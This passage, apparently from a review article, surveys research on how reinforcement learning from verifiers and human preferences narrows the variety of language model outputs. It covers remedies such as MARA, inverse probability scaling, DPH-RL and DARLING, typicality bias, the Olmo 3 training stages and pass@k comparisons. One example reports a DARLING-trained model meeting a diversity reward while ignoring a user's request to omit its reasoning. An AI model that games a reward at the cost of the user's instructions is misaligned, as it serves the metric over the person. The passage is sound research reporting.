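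Dymetman also trains a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts a sequence if the first and last symbols match, which 9 of the 27 sequences satisfy. The model's third symbol depends only on its second, so it can't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous symbol. That left at most about 3% for the other six accepted sequences, which have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone.

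The model's limits explain only the first part of this collapse. Copying all three symbols is as accurate as always writing 000 and closer to the base model, so it scores higher on the objective at every β. The last step, from three sequences to one, must come from the path the updates take, as in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues. Dymetman also finds that a model able to represent the filtered model still collapses at small β, and that starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduces the collapse.

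Dymetman also fits the same limited model directly to the filtered model, using a measure that penalises missing outputs. The result is more varied, but the verifier accepts only 39% of its outputs, compared with 35% for the base model. A model this limited has to give up either accuracy or variety. Large language models are far more flexible, and GX-Chen and colleagues assume they can match the target closely. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple verifiers, no model that writes token by token can match it closely, but it is unknown how much this matters for ordinary mathematics or code.

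### Changing the reward

If the target distribution is too concentrated, one remedy is to change the scores that define it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which adds a few steps to ordinary training:

1. Sample a batch of outputs and score them.
2. Mark as good every output that scores at least a threshold τ.
3. Among the good outputs, choose as the anchor the one with the highest base-model probability.
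4. Replace the score of each good output with the anchor's score plus β · log(base probability of the anchor / base probability of the output).
5. Leave the other scores alone and run the usual update.

The bonus exactly offsets the base model's preference. In the running example, at β = 0.001, the three correct answers would score 1, 1.0018 and 1.0034, and the target would give all three the same probability.

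When asked to produce 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often without losing accuracy. The gains on open-ended chat were smaller. With Qwen3-1.7B, the better of two MARA variants gave 4.62 distinct responses per prompt, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the base model. It also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training. But its diversity measured by embeddings was 0.193, the same as GRPO's and below the base model's 0.220.

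MARA has no effect without a KL penalty, since its bonus is proportional to β, the penalty's coefficient. It also equalises the probability of each text rather than of each idea, so a method that can be worded in many ways still gets a larger share. Because the bonus grows with rarity, a wrong output that the base model rarely produces will score higher than common correct answers if the verifier accepts it.

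Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy called inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. Suppose five of eight samples give correct answer A, one gives correct answer B and two are wrong. Each A sample earns 1 / (5/8) = 1.6 and the B sample earns 1 / (1/8) = 8. In the simplified softmax model, this scaling shrinks the log-ratio of two equally rewarded answers whenever one is more probable than the other, and probabilities settle in proportion to reward.

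The group's mean reward in this example is 2, so every A has a negative advantage. Training therefore makes a correct answer less likely merely because it is common, even while the model still makes mistakes. When rewards are graded, making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward has another drawback. If one outcome earned a reward of 1 and a hundred others earned 0.1 each, the poor outcomes would together take 91% of the probability.

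The method did well on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which researchers can list every valid answer. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, and measured the share of valid answers that it recovered:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

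The method depends on a small group of samples to estimate how common each outcome is. With groups of four, recovery on the causal task was only 17.6%, while larger groups gave 25.6% to 43.9%, depending on the settings. With long texts, no two samples match, so every outcome has the same share of the group and the scaling has no effect unless a separate method sorts outputs into modes.

Both papers also test drug design, counting how many different molecules a model proposes that score above a threshold. On the SYNTH task, with a threshold of 0.85, inverse probability scaling found 1,580 molecules, while the established method, REINVENT, found 418. But GX-Chen and colleagues report 1,614 for REINVENT on a task of the same name, and 1,796 with MARA. The set-ups may differ, but the gap between the two REINVENT results makes the nearly fourfold gain from inverse probability scaling hard to interpret.

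### Changing the penalty

The usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's outputs, so an answer that the model has stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty. The forward KL divergence averages over the base model's outputs instead. It becomes very large if the trained model stops giving an answer that the base model often gave, so people call it mass-covering.

Switching to a forward penalty does not by itself prevent this concentration. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then β · π_base(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equally scored answers still keep their base ratios. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model but differ in score by 0.1, the odds at β = 0.001 are about 200 to 1. That is far below the 10⁴³ to 1 under the reverse penalty, but the lower-scoring output still has very little probability.

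*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by applying the penalty and the reward to different questions. Its method, DPH-RL, samples eight answers to each question from the base model. Questions that the model usually gets right, such as six times out of eight, go into an easier set, and the rest go into a harder set. On the harder set, the model trains on reward with no penalty. On the easier set, it trains only to stay close to the base model, either by imitating stored correct answers or by minimising a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

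They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, a benchmark of such tasks, and on Spider, a similar benchmark that it hadn't trained on. They also tested the same models on mathematics:

| | Bird, one try | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
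| Ordinary KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, DPH-RL recovered only part of the coverage that GRPO lost, and the ordinary KL penalty did almost as well. DPH-RL's clearest advantage was on mathematics, where it prevented the model from forgetting skills outside the training task. That is valuable, but it differs from keeping several solutions to one problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that training with the ordinary KL penalty produced a single style of solution, while training with forward KL produced several. When they used every question for both purposes, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the base model's score, but accuracy on one try fell to 57.4, below GRPO's.

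In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher, Dymetman and colleagues (2025) use the filtered model directly as the training target. They use a family of divergences whose adjustable parameter, α, sets the balance between precision and coverage. On a Lean theorem-proving benchmark, their method had better coverage than all earlier methods. The three-symbol model illustrates why increasing coverage may reduce precision.

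### Rewarding several answers together

Pass@K objectives reward a group of K samples if at least one is correct. For 0/1 scores, they don't distinguish between correct answers to the same question, so they aren't a direct cure for narrowing. For one question, pass@K is 1 − (1 − J)ᴷ, and its gradient is K(1 − J)ᴷ⁻¹ times the gradient of J, so the update changes in size but not in direction. With K = 8, this factor is about 90 times as large for a question that the model gets right 5% of the time as for one that it gets right half the time.

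In the softmax model, the more likely of two correct answers still pulls ahead of the other, at the rate K(1 − J)ᴷ(pᵢ − pⱼ). Narrowing is slower mainly because updates nearly stop once the model answers a question fairly reliably. A pass@k objective therefore preserves the range of questions a model can solve more than the range of methods it uses.

Takashiro and colleagues improve on PKPO, an earlier method of this kind. PKPO gives correct answers a positive or zero advantage and wrong answers an advantage of zero, so it never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer. Their version, MaxPO, subtracts a baseline so that the advantages in each group average zero. Compared with PKPO, training with MaxPO at K = 2 raised average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GRPO remained competitive for small numbers of samples.

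In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several distinct answers in a single output and reward it for each correct one. Repeating an answer adds no reward, so the training favours finding a second correct answer. On DDXPlus, a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, 79% of the listed diagnoses were correct, compared with 62% when a model trained to give one answer was sampled three times. The list also used about 40% fewer tokens. However, the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%.

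When the researchers asked the single-answer model for a list, its share of correct diagnoses rose to 67% and nearly all its answers were distinct. A different prompt could therefore recover much of the missing variety. On short programming tasks, training on lists had no such drawback, and accuracy on the first answer rose from 29% to 49%.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score open-ended writing by multiplying each response's quality score by how much it differs from the rest of its group. A classifier trained on human labels decides whether two responses are equivalent, and a response's diversity is the share of the others that differ from it. If seven of eight responses compare time to a river and one compares it to a thief, each river response has a diversity of 1/7 and the thief response has a diversity of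 1. Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a quality score of zero earns nothing, however unusual it is, and the two scores don't need to be on the same scale.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO cut the number of distinct responses per prompt from 5.28 to 2.08, while this method, called DARLING, reached 5.49. DARLING also won more quality comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, scoring 55.2% against 48.7% for GRPO. This is the strongest evidence here that variety need not reduce quality, although the judge was another language model.

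DARLING also adds a second verifier, which a model can learn to satisfy too. In one example from Li, Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and asks the model to leave out its reasoning. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops in four answers, but every answer included a long justification.

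## Human preferences as the verifier

An answer checker gives every correct answer the same score, but people prefer some good answers to others. Raters who compare two good jokes or two good summaries still have to pick one, and a reward model fitted to their choices will usually score the two differently. In RLHF, these differences push the model to stop producing some good answers, in addition to the drift that occurs even when scores are equal.

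### RLHF compared with imitation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an early controlled comparison that later papers routinely cite. They took LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, and had it summarise Reddit posts in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the summaries that accompany about 120,000 posts.
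- RLHF continued from the fine-tuned model, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and a KL penalty with β = 0.05.
- Best-of-16 involved no further training. The fine-tuned model wrote 16 summaries, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest.

To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over posts. Across-input diversity is the variety among summaries of different posts, using one summary from each. It is low when the model writes in much the same way whatever the post is about.

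RLHF gave much lower per-input diversity than fine-tuning, both in the summaries' wording and in embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Across-input diversity also fell, but by much less. On the first two measures, best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied across posts as the fine-tuned model's, although best-of-16 used the same kind of reward model as RLHF. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain the fall in across-input diversity, and the reinforcement learning must have added to it.

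Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, should have kept the model closer to the fine-tuned one and so preserved more of its variety. When Kirk and colleagues raised it, performance fell, as they expected, but per-input diversity fell too. This is hard to reconcile with the optimum of the penalised objective, which suggests that the trained models were some way from it.

The RLHF model's outputs were less varied, but GPT-4 judged its summaries better than the fine-tuned model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. Both models did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF was no more robust to the change of material. The clearest gain in generalisation came in a second task, following instructions, where the RLHF model did much better than the fine-tuned model on multi-step instructions unlike those in training.

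Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but their evidence for better generalisation comes mostly from instruction following, and their evidence for lower diversity comes mostly from summarisation. RLHF generalised best on instruction following, where initial tests found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that their diversity measures, designed for short texts, didn't work on long answers. The summarisation results alone show a trade-off between quality and diversity.

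### A taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data would narrow a model even if the reward model reproduced the raters' choices perfectly. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, they will favour typical text over unusual text of the same quality. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

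r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_base(y) + noise,

where r_true is the real quality of response y, π_base(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability stands in for typicality, since that model learned from a huge amount of ordinary text.

The effect on training follows from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β). The bias contributes exp(α · log π_base(y) / β), which equals π_base(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the base probability that was already there gives

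π\*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and α/β is 4. Each probability is raised to the fifth power, giving 0.078 and 0.010. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 88% and 12%, and the effective number of modes falls from 1.96 to 1.43. An unbiased verifier would have left the probabilities at 60% and 40%. Because the exponent depends on the ratio α/β, even a weak bias can greatly narrow the model's outputs when the KL penalty is weak.

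To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

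This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear response may also be more predictable. In that case, α partly reflects real quality.

It is also hard to tell how much narrowing an α of 0.57 would cause. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 200-token response, 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.003 on the total. If the reward has the same scale as the ratings, the exponent is then about 1.06 at β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, and about 3.9 at β = 0.001. An exponent of 1.06 would sharpen the odds between two equally good answers only slightly, while 3.9 would sharpen them a great deal.

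Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity at each stage of training in Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter versions to continue poems, embedding diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, roughly halved the remaining diversity. But about 70% of the total loss came during supervised fine-tuning, when typicality bias in preference data could have played no part.

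Reward models can also give different scores to answers that raters consider about equal. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of responses to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each response or pair. They compared these judgements with scores from language models, reward models and judge models. All three kinds of score matched the human average less well when the responses were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed.

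This finding may not mean that the scorer's errors are larger than usual, because a correlation tends to fall when the items being compared differ little. But narrowing depends on the size of the errors relative to the real differences. When two responses are equally good, the optimum favours whichever one the scorer mistakenly rates higher.

### Asking for several answers at once

A narrowed model may still be able to produce answers that it no longer gives by default. Zhang and colleagues propose drawing them out with a prompting method they call verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The researchers explain that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke. The most typical response to a request for a distribution is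 a range of different jokes.

In their creative writing tests, this prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of ordinary requests. When the Tulu model continued poems after DPO, the prompt raised diversity from 10.8% to about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, particularly in small models. In large models, variants that had the model reason first or spread its answers over several turns avoided this loss.

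Zhang and colleagues also asked people how different pairs of outputs were, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, while the probabilities produced most of the gain for poems and stories.

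The extra variety can be useful for training other models. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, had a third model solve them, and fine-tuned small models on the questions and solutions. The small models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with questions written one per request, but rose to 34.3% with questions from a plain list and to 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling.

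*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from verbalized sampling over a good list prompt, and left it out of the main experiments for this reason. The paper's appendix compares it with a request for all possible answers to simple questions that have many. With up to 100 answers per question, Llama 8B covered 92.4% of the valid answers with the ordinary request and 89.3% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8% and 77.6%. Much of this gap seems to come from where the instruction appears. When both instructions were in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), verbalized sampling was ahead by 6 points for Llama and 1 point for GPT-4o.

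Prompting also removes only some of the narrowing. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tests a method that resets some of a post-trained model's layers to their values from before post-training. On questions with many valid answers, the partly reset models gave more varied answers than the fully post-trained ones, even when both received the verbalized sampling prompt, and remained highly accurate.

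### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with a model that had already learned to imitate examples, so they couldn't show how much variety the imitation had removed. Karouzos and colleagues could measure this because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model at every stage of training. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing.

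The versions belong to three lines that share one base model. Think reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages, and its developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

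| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full pipelines, the largest loss came from supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples and no verifier scores its outputs. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between −62 and −38 to the data. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources.

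The comparison is imperfect because Instruct was fine-tuned from the already fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. Diversity had fallen to 38% of the base model's level, and Instruct's fine-tuning raised it to 62%. This shows that broader data can restore some of the variety a model has lost, but not how much the same data would have removed from the base model.

Instruct then lost 23 points of variety during DPO, while Think, which had much less left, lost only 4. Both lines ended at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model loses its variety and how abruptly, but not where it ends up. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two lines, one of which descends from the other.

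So the verifier doesn't cause all the narrowing in a finished model. A study that compares only the base model with the final one will attribute the effects of imitation to reward. But the 93% for RL-Zero doesn't prove that verifiers are harmless, for several reasons.

Reinforcement learning barely improved these models on some of the tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the RL-Zero models solved 50 to 61% and the base model about 56%, compared with 93% for Think. Training that hardly changes accuracy can be expected to leave diversity unchanged. When the verifier had more effect, the loss of diversity could be large. On the same problems, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's.

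The one comparison at equal accuracy used algebra problems. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics solved about 49% of them, and so did Think when the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's. This supports the view that imitation did more of the narrowing, although Think wasn't trained to answer without reasoning.

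Verifiers may also have shaped the examples that Think imitated. DeepSeek-R1, one of its two teachers, was trained with RLVR, so any narrowing in R1 could have passed to Think through the data. Olmo 3 also provides little evidence about human taste, because its preference pairs came largely from models and its reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards.

The type of reward also affected diversity. RL-Zero models trained to follow precise instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those trained on code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that more specific rewards reduce diversity more.

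How much of the loss matters depends on the task. On HumanEval, nearly all of it was the removal of errors, but on mathematics more than half was narrowing among correct outputs. Repeated sampling also helps less after narrowing. On GSM8K, taking the majority answer of 16 samples improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, though Think had much less room to improve. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the exercises on one try and Instruct 81.2%, but with 16 tries Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

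Think lost the most diversity on tasks where people hold different views. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, it kept only 22% of the base model's diversity after fine-tuning and the later stages. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, but Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a real range of opinions or just inconsistency.

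They also conclude that users can't undo the narrowing when they run the model, because stopping Think from reasoning first didn't bring its variety back. But that tests only one intervention, and verbalized sampling recovered a good deal of variety in other models. Their own figures for summaries also contradict the claim. Without reasoning, the diversity of Think's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it more than doubled for one of the two sets of news articles. Summary quality fell sharply for at least that set of articles, so some of the added variety may have come from bad summaries.

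*The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, identifies a further cause of narrowing that involves no verifier. Chat models receive their input in a template, with special markers that show who is speaking. Yun and colleagues found that these markers made responses to open-ended prompts more alike, even at a high sampling temperature.

### Similar answers from different models

If raters everywhere like typical text, models from different companies should converge on the same answers. Jiang and colleagues looked for such convergence in more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They sampled 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. For 79% of the requests, responses from a single model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with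 averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two texts that answer the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

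Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Their current text describes the figure for unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

The best-known example in the dispute is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the responses of 25 models and saw two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in responses from 43 of the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in only 3.3%, with many other comparisons making up the rest. The responses therefore didn't form two groups, but they varied little. Time was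 an unusually favourable example for the claim that models respond alike, since its responses were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Neither study shows whether the models are less varied than people. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and human writers might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

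They also tested whether rewording the request would help, trying five alternatives across 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This wording nearly tripled one embedding measure of variety over the whole pool of responses, from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The new wording mostly added variety in expression.

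All of this is indirect evidence about whether preferences narrow models. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare models before and after training on preferences, and they leave the cause open. Models could resemble one another because their raters have similar tastes, or because they learned from the same web pages or from one another's outputs.

### More variety among good outputs

Preference training can increase the variety of usable answers a model gives, as Shypula and colleagues found for code. They report the same overall result for creative writing, and it holds when preference-trained models are compared with either base models or models that had only learned from examples.

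How reassuring this is depends on what counts as good. Shypula and colleagues removed the goal from 108 programming problems and left only a description of the input, so that a model could write any program. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. A program that returned its input unchanged would pass. The test therefore mainly rewards models for writing code that runs, which base models often fail to do.

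For stories, a judge model rated quality and similarity from 0 to 1, and each pair's score was the product of the two stories' qualities and their dissimilarity. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.4 and a dissimilarity of 0.8, and a tuned model's have a quality of 0.8 and a dissimilarity of 0.4. The base model scores 0.13 and the tuned model 0.26. The tuned model scores twice as high although its stories differ half as much, because quality is counted twice. That may be the right measure for a writer who wants a few good premises, but it can't show whether a model has kept the ideas it had before tuning.

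A model can also be too varied for its purpose. If it is meant to imitate a population, as in a simulated survey, answers that vary more than people's are as much an error as a single repeated answer. A verifier that rewarded variety for its own sake would make the excess variation worse.

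## Correctness checkers and the loss of alternative solutions

Answer checkers and unit tests give every correct solution the same score, so they don't pass on raters' preference for typical text. A model trained against them can still drift towards the solutions it already favours, because it samples those more often. The first evidence that this matters in practice was the finding that a base model, given enough tries, often solves more questions than the same model after RLVR.

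### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with their base models on mathematics, code and questions about images, using open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one try per question, the RLVR models did better. As the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead with 128 tries.

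The gap also widened during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, and with each, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its entropy matched the base model's, recovered only a little of the lost coverage.

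Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach and adds no new reasoning. Part of their evidence is that the base models solved nearly all the questions the trained models did. They also report that the base model gives high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two questions, with 16 responses to each. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, did more than RLVR. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of tries.

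### Questions gained and lost

An average can hide turnover, because a model may gain some questions and lose others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore compared models question by question. They sampled the same number of answers from each model before and after training, usually in the thousands, and counted a question as solved if the verifier accepted at least one answer. Across mathematics, code, logic puzzles and factual questions, they found:

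| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but both are small compared with the number of questions the models kept. Some of the turnover must be luck. If a model solves a question once in 5,000 tries, a sample of 4,000 answers will contain a success only about half the time. Luck should produce gains about as often as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could easily explain 23 against 16.

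RLVR also did worse than imitation over many tries when both started from the same model and used the same questions. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, once by fine-tuning and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one try, and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%. With 256 tries, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.1%.

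*The Invisible Leash* also reports that ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO showed the same pattern. Training can therefore make a model less certain about each token while its answers become more alike. However, the fall in answer entropy isn't evidence of narrowing, because the measure includes wrong and unfinished answers and most of these questions have only one right answer.

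Newer models show a smaller disadvantage at large k, as in the slight fall in pass@64 that *What Broke & Why* reports for Qwen3-14B. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-8B, on 120 questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
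| Before RLVR | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| After RLVR | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Base model with a few of the trained model's choices | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

The trained model still leads with 64 tries and trails by only 1.5 points with 256. In the last row, the base model writes the solution, but the trained model's choice replaces the base model's at a few positions. This mixture keeps most of the gain in accuracy and solves more questions with 256 tries than either model alone. It seems that most of what RLVR teaches lies in a few decisions, and that a model could learn them without losing coverage.

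### Do many tries reward lucky guesses?

With enough tries, a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would solve about 23% of the questions in 256 tries and almost all in 8,192. Guessing also favours the base model, because its wrong answers are more varied. On the 2024 AIME, Wu and colleagues found that the base model solved 93.3% of questions in 8,192 tries and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Lucky guesses could account for this difference of three questions out of 30.

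Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, those a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they set aside one ambiguous case for the base model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's advantage at the numbers of tries they used. They also found that the curves crossed in the same way on coding problems, where passing every unit test by luck is much harder. Guessing is a stronger objection to results that depend on thousands of tries at questions with short answers.

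A user without a checker also gains little from the base model's wider coverage, since the one right answer may be among 255 wrong ones. Coverage matters most when something such as a set of tests or a proof checker can pick out the right answer, and in further training, which can only reinforce solutions the model samples.

### The overtraining account

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that coverage falls because training continues on questions the model can already solve. Suppose one of eight sampled answers is correct, which suggests a success rate of about 1/8. At that rate, pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵ short of 1. Further training on that question can still raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256. Meanwhile, each update concentrates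 probability on the solutions that the model samples most.

In standard training, most updates go to such questions. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. The share of problems with at least seven correct answers rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass, accuracy rose from 69% to 77% on the training problems but levelled off at about 72% on new ones. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

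If this account is right, the effect of an update on coverage should depend on how often the model already solves the question. To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained separate models, each only on problems with zero, one, four or eight correct answers out of eight. Training on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct answers tended to lower it, and the declines were larger at higher success rates.

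When all eight sampled answers are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Yuan and colleagues made learning possible in this case by giving each wrong answer a reward of −1, without subtracting the group average. Each update shifted probability from the sampled mistakes to other answers, including correct solutions that the model hadn't yet sampled.

On this account, a fall in pass@256 can also hide real gains. Yuan and colleagues tracked the questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number that the base model had solved became unsolved. Part of this gain is probably due to chance. A question with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256. The experiment that trained only on unsolved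 problems is better evidence of real gains, because it raised overall coverage.

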